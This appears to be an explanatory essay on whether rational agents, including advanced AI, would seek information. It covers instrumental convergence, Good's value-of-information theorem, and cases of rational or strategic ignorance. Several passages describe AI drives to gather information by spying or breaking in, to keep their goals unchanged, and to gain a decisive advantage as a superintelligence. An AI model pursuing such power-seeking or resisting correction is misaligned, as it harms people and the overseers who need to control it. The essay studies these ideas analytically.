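# Why rational reasons for not knowing leave the drive to gather information largely intact

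## Why would almost any agent want more knowledge?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. A shoe company and a malaria charity have different purposes, yet both keep money in the bank, try to stay in operation, and pay for surveys of the places where they work. Researchers who study advanced AI apply the same reasoning to artificial agents because it lets them predict some of what a capable agent would do even when nobody knows its final goals.

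In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) later imagined a chess robot that cares only about winning games against good players. Even this robot could use computing power, and money to spend on chess books and tutors. Omohundro also expected such systems to seek information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

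The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its usual statement, and credited Omohundro's papers as pioneering. It runs roughly as follows. There are several things whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list has five entries: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Information comes in under cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning makes for better decisions, and for similar reasons, Bostrom writes, agents will tend to place instrumental value on "many kinds of information". (Bostrom dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns without feeling any drive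 to do so.)

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Agents have several goals at once and may not sacrifice the others for one of them. Thorstad has many uses for money, for example, but would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. Neither claim settles how far an agent would go. Thorstad is arguing against the view that AI systems will seek power to a catastrophic degree, and another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, doubts that power is a convergent goal at all. The argument is easier to make for knowledge than for power, since learning a fact often takes nothing from anyone. But showing that agents will pursue knowledge, and how far, still requires some account of how useful a piece of information is and what the agent gives up to get it.

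### The value of information

Decision theory supplies the first half of that account. An agent chooses among acts, written a. How things turn out also depends on a state of the world, s, which the agent does not control: the weather, say. P(s) is the probability the agent gives to s, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a when s holds, a number for how good the result is by the agent's own standards. An agent that has to choose now takes the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities of the states:

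without = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

Now let the agent run a test before it chooses. The test has several possible results, e. After seeing e the agent replaces P(s) with P(s | e), the probability of s given e, and takes whichever act is best by the new numbers. Before the test, that prospect has the expected utility

with = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s)

The value of a piece of information is the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it.

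The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this difference is never negative if the test is free. Torsell (2024) tells the history in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability that rests on more evidence to one that rests on less, if both are correct relative to their evidence, and Good answered with a short proof in a three-page note. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had already published a closely related argument in 1931, Frank Ramsey had left a version in two manuscript pages, and Leonard Savage had proved one in a 1954 book.

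1. The probability of getting result e, times the probability of s given e, is the probability of both together, P(s, e). So "with" equals Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e) u(a, s).
2. Adding P(s, e) over all the results gives back P(s). So "without" equals maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) u(a, s).
3. Let a₀ be the act the agent would choose without the test. After any result e, a₀ is still available, and the agent leaves it only for something that scores at least as well given e. So for each e, maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e) u(a, s) is at least Σₛ P(s, e) u(a₀, s).
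4. Add these inequalities over all the results. The left side adds up to "with" and the right side to "without".

Skyrms observes in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two expressions differ only in the order of two operations. With the test, the agent picks the best act for each result and then sums over the results, while without it the agent sums first and then has to pick a single act for all of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise the nation's total net income. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each State the regime that works best there. The second policy cannot produce less income overall, because it produces at least as much in every State.

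The result can also be seen without algebra. An agent that receives free information can still do what it would have done without it, whatever it learns. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses this to argue that every prospect open to the agent without the information remains open with it, so free information can widen the agent's options but not narrow them. Tarsney also shows that an agent with randomly chosen final goals is more likely than not to prefer a strictly wider set of options. This connects Good's theorem to instrumental convergence, and the argument doesn't depend on the agent having any particular goal.

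### An example with numbers

A fruit grower has to decide tonight whether to cover her trees against frost. She puts the chance of frost at 30 percent. Covering the trees protects the crop but damages some of the blossom, so a covered crop brings in 60 whatever the weather. An uncovered crop brings in 100 on a mild night and nothing after a frost.

| | Frost (probability 0.3) | No frost (probability 0.7) |
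|---|---|---|
| Cover the trees | 60 | 60 |
| Leave them open | 0 | 100 |

Without further information, she leaves the trees uncovered, because the expected value is 70, compared with 60 if she covers them. Then a free forecast becomes available that is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not frost is coming.

The forecast will warn of frost with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. After a warning, the chance of frost is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63 percent. Leaving the trees open is then worth only about 37, so she covers them and gets 60. The forecast will predict a mild night with probability 0.62. The chance of frost then drops to just under 10 percent and open trees are worth about 90, so she leaves them open. Before she sees the forecast, the whole plan is worth 0.38 × 60 + 0.62 × 90.3 = 78.8. The forecast therefore has a value of 8.8.

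The forecast sometimes harms her. With probability 0.14 it warns of a frost that never comes, and she ends up with 60 instead of 100. With probability 0.24 it warns correctly, and she ends up with 60 instead of nothing. The expected gain is 0.24 × 60 = 14.4 and the expected loss is 0.14 × 40 = 5.6, so the net gain is again 8.8. Good's theorem concerns only this expected net gain, calculated before the forecast arrives.

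True information can sometimes leave a person worse off. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) describes a person who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so this person would stay in. Then they learn, correctly, that it is not raining. Going out now averages 10, so they go out. But it is windy, and they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had by staying in. Such bad luck is no reason to refuse information, because the person cannot know in advance that it will happen.

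Under the theorem, the value of free information can also be exactly zero. As Pettigrew explains, the gain is positive only if the agent sees some chance of a result that would make its original choice no longer the best. If the grower's forecast were right only 60 percent of the time, a warning would raise the chance of frost to 39 percent, and she would still leave the trees open. The forecast would be informative about the weather but worth nothing to her. Taken alone, Good's theorem gives an agent a reason not to refuse free information and a reason to want information that might change what it does, but no reason to be curious about everything.

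Agents have reason to want a broad range of knowledge because they face many decisions. Suppose the grower must also decide tonight whether to hire pickers for the morning, and that her earnings from the two decisions are added together. Any forecast is now worth at least as much as before, since it can help with the pickers without making the decision about the trees worse. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that every possible source of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first amounts to the second plus a separate, parallel problem. Adding options to the same decision need not have this effect. If a neighbour offers the grower 95 for the crop tonight, she will sell regardless of the forecast, and the forecast's value falls from 8.8 to zero.

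An agent with many separate projects and a long future has more uses for a given fact than an agent with one decision to make, and it often cannot know yet which facts its later decisions will depend on. This is the best argument for broad knowledge-seeking, the gathering of information across most subjects because it may serve later decisions. The argument rests on usefulness and does not show that every fact is worth the trouble of learning.

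### What the proof assumes

Several of the assumptions are about the utilities, u(a, s). Both formulas use the same utilities, so the value of an action in a given state doesn't depend on whether the agent ran the test. Other assumptions concern the probabilities, or what the agent does once it has the result.

- The test costs nothing. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs, so the theorem does not advise anyone to read everything on a subject before writing about it. Tarsney grants that information is almost never literally free. When it has a price, the agent compares the price with the value, and the grower should pay up to 8.8 for her forecast.
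- The agent has no preference about its own beliefs. Someone who wants to reach the last chapter of a detective novel without knowing the murderer cares about their own ignorance as well as about its consequences, and the formula has no place for that.
- Nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. If a fruit buyer changes his offer on seeing the grower consult the forecast, then 60 and 100 are the wrong numbers for the case in which she looks. A party to a negotiation can lose in this way simply because the other side knows that it knows.
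- There is a single decision-maker. The states are things like frost, whose probabilities stay put while the agent makes up its mind. They are not the moves of a rival who is planning around it.
- Neither the test nor the choice of act changes which state holds. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked one last time whether he is sure, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to check.
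- The agent updates correctly, knows that it will, and then picks the act that is best by its new probabilities. Skyrms's exception is a compulsive loser who reads the evidence perfectly well and goes on to choose the worst act available.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives a more technical list of conditions: the agent's choice must not alter the probabilities of the states, its later choices must fit the plan it now prefers, and its starting probabilities must be well behaved when there are infinitely many possibilities. Philosophers have also found cases in which free information hurts an agent acting alone. Because the proof is valid, each of these cases must violate at least one of its premises.

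A broken assumption removes the guarantee, but doesn't by itself make the information harmful. Suppose the buyer pays 5 less than he otherwise would whenever he sees the grower check the forecast. She still does better by checking, with an expected 74.1 against 70. If he pays 10 less, she does better not to look, at least while he is watching. Not knowing is better only if the harm from knowing is larger than the information's benefit to the decision, and the more decisions the information helps with, the larger that harm must be.

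### Bostrom's qualifications

Bostrom did not claim that every agent would want all knowledge. In a footnote to the passage on information, he gives the same definition of its value and notes that this value is never negative, but is zero for information that will never affect any decision. He also warns that such models rest on idealisations "which are often invalid in the real world". Two of these are that knowledge has no final value, meaning that the agent does not care about knowledge for its own sake, and that agents are not transparent to other agents. The second matters more here because once others can see what an agent knows, they can respond to it.

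An agent may also prefer less knowledge because knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and room to store and process. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. In terms of the formula, the settled animal has hardly any choices left to make. When only one act is available, no result can change which act is best, so information is worth nothing, but the tissue that handles it still needs feeding. An agent with reliable expert advice at hand may likewise need little knowledge of its own.

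This does limit information gathering, but how much depends on the agent. The sea squirt needs less brain because it no longer makes choices. An agent that reads quickly, stores data easily and runs many projects is in nearly the opposite position.

Bostrom then mentions reasons unrelated to upkeep. An agent might have a final goal that involves being ignorant of certain facts. It might also face "incentives arising from strategic commitments, signaling, or social preferences". A commitment is a binding limit on one's own later choices, made so that others will respond to it. For instance, an agent that partners do not trust to keep a bargain will miss out on good deals, so it might do well to bind itself and let them check that it has. Signalling concerns what others infer about an agent from what they observe, and social preferences are other parties' wishes about what it believes or wants.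 For more on such cases, Bostrom points to a companion paper, *Information Hazards* (2011), a typology of the harms that true information can do. Bostrom says all of these reasons often matter to human beings, who live among others that watch them and draw conclusions.

One special case counts against all this. Suppose an agent's final goals are fairly unbounded, so that it can always use more of what it wants, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, an agent far beyond human ability. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage and shape the future to suit itself. "At least in this special case", Bostrom writes, a rational agent would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement. His claim extends to information only because he values information and enhancement for similar reasons. Tarsney reaches a compatible conclusion by another route, arguing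 that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

The case covers fewer agents than it may seem to. An agent that expects to have no rivals has little to fear from how rivals would react to its knowledge. But Bostrom also says that a superintelligence unsure whether other powerful agents exist would face strategic complications that nobody yet fully understands, and that these may seriously qualify the examples of convergent goals. An agent still working toward a decisive advantage could well have that uncertainty.

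*The Superintelligent Will* gives a general reason for agents to value knowledge and lists reasons for not having it, but it doesn't estimate how much the listed reasons weaken the general one. The dispute is over whether these exceptions restrain information gathering as a whole or only particular pieces of it. Each exception could be local, a case in which an agent does better not knowing a particular fact, at a particular time or before a particular audience. For example, the grower who should not let the buyer see her reading a frost warning still has every reason to learn about soil, pests, next year's prices and the buyer's own finances. Or the exceptions could be common enough, and hard enough to get around, that an agent would do better to hold back from learning in general.

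## When can free information hurt an agent acting alone?

Leonard Savage defended the value of free information by remarking that "the person is free to ignore the observation". Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the remark and reports that many theorists consider the point settled for anyone who acts alone. But an agent may be free to ignore a fact without being sure that it will. In each of the cases that follow, the agent prefers not to learn something because it foresees that it would then choose an act it now rates as worse, and it has no way to hold itself to its present choice.

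### Doubt about one's own updating

In Good's proof, the agent replaces P(s) with P(s | e) once it sees the result e, which philosophers call conditioning on the evidence. The proof also requires the agent to be certain in advance that it will do this. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that a rational agent often should not be certain. A person who has always conditioned correctly may still know that strokes happen and that friends much like her commit well-known fallacies. If she gave zero probability to making such errors herself, conditioning on later evidence could never make her suspect one, even if she learned that she had just taken a drug that impairs reasoning.

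Neth's simplest case concerns Ann, who knows that a coin is fair and will be tossed twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning 1 if she is right and losing 2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. Declining is better, because by her current probabilities the bet is worth −0.5. She can watch the first toss before deciding. It has no bearing on the second, but Ann thinks there is some chance, ε, that she will commit the gambler's fallacy. After seeing heads she would then be 90 percent sure of tails, and vice versa, so she would take the bet. If she avoids the fallacy, she will decline just as she would have without watching, so watching lowers her expected winnings by ε/2.

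The first toss was useless in this example, but Ann may do better not to see it even when it is useful. In a second case, the coin has an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, Ann should think the second will land heads with probability 2/3, and likewise for tails. She can decline to bet, or make a small or large bet on either side.

| | If right | If wrong | Value at probability 1/2 | Value at 2/3 | Value at 0.95 |
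|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small bet | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Large bet | 2 | −10 | −4 | −2 | 1.40 |

1. If Ann decides without watching, each side has probability 1/2 and she can expect 0.
2. If she watches and conditions properly, she makes the small bet on whichever side came up. That is worth 1/3.
3. If she watches and reads too much into a single toss, she becomes 95 percent sure of the same side again. The large bet now looks best to her. By her present reckoning the true probability is still 2/3, and the large bet is worth −2.
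4. With a chance ε of overconfidence, watching is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε. This falls below zero when ε is greater than 1/7.

If Ann has a 10 percent chance of becoming overconfident, the first toss is worth 0.10 to her, and at 20 percent it is worth −0.13. (Neth sets the mistaken confidence at 90 percent, which makes the small and large bets tie at 0.8. Setting it at 95 percent breaks the tie.) Ann's only reason for looking away is that she might become overconfident, even if she never does.

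Neth generalises this in two theorems, which assume that the agent's errors are unrelated to which act is in fact best. First, doubt about one's updating never raises the value of information. Second, if there is any chance of error, free information has negative value for some set of options. Suppose the agent ought to have probability r after the evidence but might mistakenly have a higher probability q. If it is offered a bet that wins a or loses b, with b/(a + b) between r and q, it will accept if it has made the mistake, though beforehand it would prefer not to. For Ann's large bet the ratio is 10/12, or about 0.83, which lies between 0.67 and 0.95.

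Neth thinks this explains a good deal of ordinary behaviour. A teacher may mark essays without seeing the names so as not to give too much weight to a student's last grade, and an investor may avoid checking daily prices to keep from trading on noise. Both refuse only specific information, and the teacher still reads the essays.

### Evidence that the agent may misjudge

Good also assumed that the possible results of a test exclude one another and that the agent can tell which one it got. Pettigrew gives an example in which the first assumption fails. A man has a handkerchief in his pocket that is rose, teal or ochre, with equal probability. If you ask him the color, he will say "rose or teal" when it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. You may take a bet that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. The bet has an expected value of −1/3, so you decline.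 But if you ask and condition on what he says, the probability of teal rises to 1/2 either way. You will then take the bet, so you should not ask.

The harm here comes from reasoning poorly about a true answer. He says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre. Someone who conditions on his having said it will decline the bet after that answer and accept it after the other, which makes asking worth +1/3. Pettigrew reports a proof by Miriam Schoenfield that conditioning on having received the evidence is the best plan in all such cases. Philosophers still dispute whether an agent can always follow this plan, because it sometimes may not know exactly what evidence it has.

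Ahmed and Salow use such a case from Timothy Williamson. A clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings, and a person looking at it can place the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, her evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she becomes 67 percent confident that the position is even, and she is wrong. She is misled in the same way at every position. Suppose she can buy two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the position is odd and the other if it is even. Before looking she buys neither, but after looking she always buys the losing one. If she knew that her evidence was exactly "52 to 54", she could infer that the hand was at 53, but her eyesight is too blurred for her to know exactly which positions her evidence leaves open.

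The example works only if she gives each neighbouring position a probability above 25 percent. If her confidence peaks sharply on the true position, she should look. She should also look if the bets concern which half of the dial the hand is on, as Pettigrew points out for a similar clock with twelve positions.

Some philosophers reject the clock example because they doubt its account of eyesight. Das's *The Value of Biased Information* gives a case that doesn't rely on that account. A person about to enter a room is 99 percent sure that one wall is both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5 percent chance that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and a 0.5 percent chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood scented with sandalwood perfume. Das assumes that a sense gives evidence about the wall only when it isn't being fooled. If the wall is red sandalwood, she learns both facts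 and becomes certain. If it is white, she learns only that it is sandalwood, and her confidence that it is both red and sandalwood rises to 0.99/0.995, or about 99.5 percent. The perfumed wall gives the same figure, so her confidence rises in all three cases.

She can choose either 0.9925 for certain or a bet that pays 1 if the wall is both red and sandalwood. Before entering, she would take the certain sum, because she values the bet at only 0.99. Once inside, she will always take the bet. By her estimate before entering, going in before she chooses therefore lowers her expected payoff by 0.0025. She could avoid this loss by counting as evidence only that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood, which is true in all three situations and leaves her 99 percent confident that the wall is red and sandalwood. Das replies that people can misjudge appearances too. Someone who expects scalding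 water, for example, may briefly mistake an icy sensation for a hot one. He adds that if all evidence were about appearances, an infant would need some reason, prior to any experience, to dismiss the possibility that everything she sees is an illusion.

### Probabilities and decision rules that Good did not allow

Good's formulas give each state a single probability, but many philosophers think a rational agent might not have one. Wheeler would pay up to 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 if Germany wins the next World Cup, and would sell such a ticket for no less than 90. Between those prices he would neither buy nor sell. One way to represent this is a set of probabilities for a German win, from 0.1 to 0.9.

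Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show how such a set of probabilities can make free information unwelcome. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin will pick the urn from which a marble is drawn. You can bet on black, winning 3 or losing 1. However the marbles are divided, the chance of black is exactly 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of 1. Then someone offers to tell you which urn the coin has picked. Whether you learn that it is X or Y, the chance of black could then be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn might hold any number of black marbles from none to ten. Statisticians call it dilation when the range of probabilities widens whichever result you learn.

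What the agent does next depends on how it chooses when its probabilities form a range. Under the maximin rule, it takes the option with the best worst case. After learning the urn, the worst case for the bet is −1, so a maximin agent declines and gets 0. Because it can foresee this, it would pay any amount less than 1 not to learn which urn it is. Bradley and Steele picture the agent as a committee. Mrs. Black is sure that the black marbles are all in X, and Mr. White is sure they are all in Y. Either of them, deciding alone, would want to know the urn, since they could then bet only when they expected to win, for an expected gain of 1.5. But both know that the committee will refuse to bet after hearing which urn it is, so both vote not to hear it.

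A more permissive rule allows any option that no alternative beats on every probability in the set. That rule allows the agent either to learn the urn or to refuse. Bradley and Steele prove that their version of the rule sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires the agent to do so.

*When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) gives the more familiar example of a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor does not know which. Suppose one in ten such patients has tuberculosis. A doctor who ignores the address and always diagnoses flu is wrong 10 percent of the time. A doctor who uses the address, and allows for every possible link between address and disease, can no longer assign a usable probability to either disease.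 The best worst-case policy is then to pick a diagnosis at random, which is wrong half the time. The doctor can avoid this harm by leaving the address out of the diagnosis, without refusing to learn it.

Attitudes to risk can have the same effect. Ahmed and Salow use a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 100. Offered a choice between a million dollars for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on 1, five million on 2 to 11 and a million on the rest, most people take the certain million. But if both options pay nothing on 12 to 100, most people prefer the gamble, now a 10 percent chance of five million, to the alternative, now an 11 percent chance of one million. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences, but several rival theories allow it. Suppose a person with both preferences can find out, before choosing, whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is, she faces the same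 choice in both problems, between a million for certain and a 10/11 chance of five million. Whichever she picks will conflict with her earlier preference in one of the problems, and in that problem she would rather not find out.

Free information can also hurt an agent whose probabilities violate countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of separate possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. An agent that follows this rule only for finite lists can treat every whole number as equally likely, giving each one probability zero. If such an agent knows nothing about two whole numbers, then by symmetry it gives the second an even chance of being larger. A ticket that pays one dollar if the second is larger is therefore worth 50 cents to it. Suppose it then learns that the first number is a million. Only a million whole numbers are that size or smaller, and each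 has probability zero, so the agent becomes certain that the second number is larger and would buy the ticket at 90 cents. The same would happen whatever the first number was, so before finding out, the agent expects that doing so would lead it to pay 90 cents for a ticket it values at 50, a loss of 40 cents. Neth cites Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld for the general result that such probabilities can make an agent avoid information.

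The last case in this group is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theory rates an act by what doing it would indicate about the world, so an agent that follows the theory takes only the closed box. If the agent looked inside first, it would take both boxes whatever it saw. It expects that the predictor would have foreseen this and left the closed box empty, so it declines to look. Pettigrew reports a proof by Michael Nielsen that, within a broad family of decision theories, only certain causal ones, which rate an act by what it would bring about, always favour free information.

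### Self-control

Good's formulas use the same utilities before and after the test. The economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, studied people whose priorities shift as a temptation comes closer. For example, a smoker who is trying to stop gives equal weight today to the pleasure of a cigarette tomorrow, which is worth 4, and the harm it will do later. Tomorrow he will give the harm only half as much weight. He thinks the harm is equally likely to be 6 or 12, an average of 9. If he learns nothing, tomorrow he will count it as 4.5 and abstain. If he finds out that it is 12, he will also abstain. But if he finds out that it is 6, he will count it as 3 and smoke, which by today's weights is worth 4 − 6 = −2. Since this has a probability of one half, finding out lowers his expected utility by 1, and he is better off not asking.

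Bradley and Steele describe Odysseus as having this kind of problem. He knows that the Sirens' song will make him jump overboard, so he treats his future self as another player whose moves he can predict but not control. Ann and the smoker reason the same way. But Odysseus wants to hear the song, and does, because his crew have tied him to the mast.

### Is refusal rational, or is something else wrong?

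Wheeler describes "lore" according to which learning has a hidden drawback in every supposed exception. On this view, once the drawback is counted, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off and Good's theorem still holds. This is right about some cases, such as the reader of a mystery who does not want to learn who the murderer is too soon. Bradley and Steele say that this information is not free in Good's sense, because it changes the value of reading the book.

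Wheeler answers with a case in which the agent learns only how a fair coin landed. Let F be the claim that either Germany wins the World Cup and the coin lands heads, or Germany fails to win and it lands tails. Since the coin is fair, F has probability 1/2 whatever Germany's chances are. The agent must either bet one euro on F at even odds, which has an expected value of 0, or pay 50 cents to avoid the bet. Before seeing the coin, a maximin agent bets. Afterwards, F is as uncertain as Germany's result, with a probability anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, so the bet's worst-case expected value is −0.80 euros. The agent now pays the 50 cents, even though seeing the coin changed neither the payoffs nor the available options.

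Counting the bad later choice as a cost of the information would make the advice never to avoid free information true by definition, because "free" would then just mean "not worth avoiding". Bradley and Steele make much the same objection to defending the advice this way.

Others conclude from these cases that a decision theory needs repair if it tells an agent to pay for ignorance. Neth quotes Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld as saying that the only theory they know of that never permits this is expected utility with a single, countably additive prior. Ahmed and Salow doubt that this is a neutral test. Evidence that does not settle a question can move an agent away from the truth as well as towards it, and people who care about risk in the way the lottery illustrates may reasonably mind that. Neth goes further and argues that the objection "loses much of its dialectical force" because expected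 utility theory fails the test too. In Neth's example, Ann maximises expected utility and still refuses to watch the toss.

It loses some of its force, but perhaps less than Neth suggests. Ann refuses because she expects to make a mistake, and she would look if the chance of a mistake fell far enough. The maximin agent refuses even though it expects to make no mistakes by its own rule. That still looks like a fault in the rule, and is a reason to prefer Bradley and Steele's permissive alternative, under which no agent has to pay to avoid information. Ann doesn't seem to be doing anything wrong, since refusing free information can be rational for an agent with her doubts and her choice of bets.

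### Would a more capable agent have fewer of these problems?

Ann's problem shrinks quickly as her reasoning improves. If she put the chance of overconfidence at one in a thousand, watching the first toss would be worth 0.331 to her, against 0.333 for someone with no doubts at all. She would refuse to watch only if her mistaken bet were worth about −333 instead of −2. Neth remarks that AI agents, like anything physical, can malfunction, so the chance of error never reaches zero, and by his theorem there is still some set of options for which information hurts. But the theorem doesn't show that an agent will often meet such options. An agent could also have a different doubt, however reliable it became. It might be sure that it will follow whatever rule is rational and yet be unsure whether that rule is conditioning. Neth cites Igor Douven's argument that a rival rule sometimes reaches the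 truth faster.

The problems with evidence also narrow. An agent that knows how an answer came about will not be misled by the handkerchief, and a finer instrument reduces the blur on the clock, although some will remain at the finest scale. More data often resolves dilation. Grünwald and Halpern find that a statistician who starts from a standard all-purpose prior can do worse with a few observations than by ignoring the information. As observations accumulate, the same method does almost as well as ignoring the information in the worst case and much better in most others. An agent that cannot use one fact therefore often has a reason to learn others. The doctor who cannot use an address today has a reason to collect records of where tuberculosis patients live, and Ann has a reason to check how her past forecasts turned out.

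Greater capability does less to prevent the refusal of free information when that refusal follows from the agent's rule or preferences. A maximin agent with more computing power only foresees more reliably that it will turn down the bet on the urn. The same goes for the person with the lottery preferences, the evidential agent in front of the closed box, and anyone who insists that all whole numbers are equally likely. Intelligence alone would not solve the smoker's problem either, though an agent that managed to keep its goals and priorities fixed, as Bostrom expects many agents to try to do, would not have that problem.

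Even these agents have an alternative to ignorance if they can decide beforehand how to act on what they learn. Ahmed and Salow propose replacing "look before you leap" with a principle they call Conditionality: make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. You need not learn the answer yourself. A computer could watch the first toss and place the small bet on the same side, and Ann would get the full 1/3 without any risk from her own judgement. Following the principle cannot make an agent worse off, as the agent now judges it, because the agent can always choose a plan to do the same thing whatever the answer. Ann could also ask the bookmaker to withdraw the two large bets. She would then want to see the first toss however overconfident she expected to become.

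## How can knowing something weaken a party in a negotiation?

Ann's bookmaker offered her the same bets whether or not she had watched the first toss, but the fruit buyer paid less if he saw the grower check the forecast. A reaction like his can leave people worse off for knowing something, even if they never make mistakes and have complete self-control. Economists call it strategic ignorance when someone chooses not to learn something because of how others would respond to their knowing it.

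The idea grew out of the study of commitments. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The seller knows this and can hold out for a price close to $20,000. The buyer then makes a legally binding bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, she can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained by making some of his own options worse, which Schelling calls a paradox, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

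Being out of reach can give a bargainer the same advantage as the bet. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to make a sworn offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If the seller swears to accept no less than $19,000 and the buyer hears of it, he has to pay $19,000 or go without the house. But if they bargain by letter and the seller knows that the buyer is travelling and cannot receive one, her oath cannot influence him. If he has already sent an oath of his own, hers will only produce a deadlock, so she has a reason not to swear it. Schelling also describes a married couple arguing by telephone about where to meet for dinner. The wife wins if she says where she is going and hangs up. She only has to avoid hearing her husband's reply until he has set off for the restaurant.

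Schelling claims only that complete information is not always an advantage to someone facing a threat. He says the same of working communications and full control of one's own assets, which people ordinarily want but which can be a weakness against a particular opponent.

### Two drivers on a collision course

In one of Schelling's examples, two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Game theorists study this kind of standoff as the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each has to choose whether to swerve. A driver does best by going straight while the other swerves. If both swerve, neither wins. A driver who swerves alone loses face, but that is far better than crashing, which is what happens if neither swerves. Each driver should therefore do the opposite of what he expects the other to do.

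Suppose one driver locks his steering wheel in place and makes sure the other sees it. She now knows that he cannot swerve, so she has to. But if he had first watched her put on a blindfold, locking the wheel would have gained him nothing. She could not have seen the lock and responded to it, and he would have given up his only way of avoiding a crash. The blindfold stops him from winning by moving first, but it doesn't win her the game, and both drivers are left guessing whether the other will swerve.

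In a game of chicken, a blindfolded driver needs to be ignorant of only one thing, whether the other driver has locked his wheel, and only for the few seconds before the cars meet. Her ignorance helps only if it affects what he does. If his steering had jammed by accident, the blindfold could not make him swerve, and she would badly want to know about the jam. She would also want to know beforehand whether he is drunk, how much he fears a crash, and whether he noticed the blindfold.

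### Dividing 100 units

In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) analyse a bargaining game in which the gain from not knowing can be calculated. Two people, here called Adam and Beth, have 100 units of money to divide. Each demands a whole number of units. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Adam makes his demand first. Before he does, Beth decides whether she will see his demand before making her own. She cannot change this decision, and Adam knows what it is.

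If Beth chooses to see Adam's demand, her best reply is to ask for what is left. Adam can work this out, so he asks for 99, and she asks for 1 because the alternative is nothing. He might even ask for all 100, since Beth then gets nothing whatever she does.

If Beth chooses not to see Adam's demand, he can no longer count on her to adjust hers to it. Any two demands that add up to 100 are now stable, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own demand. For example, if Adam expects Beth to ask for 30, he should ask for 70, and if she expects him to ask for 70, she should ask for 30. Poulsen and Roos assume that the players settle on 50 each, which is the only stable outcome that treats them equally, apart from the one in which both demand everything and get nothing. Schelling called an outcome like the equal split "focal", because people choose it when each expects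 the other to expect it. If they do split equally, Beth gets 50 instead of at most 1.

The even split is an assumption about what people find natural, and rationality alone doesn't guarantee it. But Beth's reason for not looking survives a good deal of doubt about it. Suppose she asks for 50 and there is a probability q that Adam asks for more than 50. She can then expect 50(1 − q), which is more than 1 unless q is above 98 percent. The calculation is more sensitive to another assumption, that both players care only about money. If Adam feared that an informed Beth would reject an insulting offer out of spite, he would offer her more, and she would gain less by looking away. (When Poulsen and Roos ran the game in a laboratory, many players needed several rounds to learn not to look.)

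Once Adam has made his demand, seeing it can only help Beth. If he has asked for 60, she can look and take 40, whereas if she asks for 50 without looking, she gets nothing. The harm comes earlier, when Adam chooses his demand knowing that she will see it. Good's theorem does not cover this case because Adam, unlike the frost, is planning around what Beth will know. She needs to avoid seeing his demand only until she has made her own.

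### Leaving a report unread

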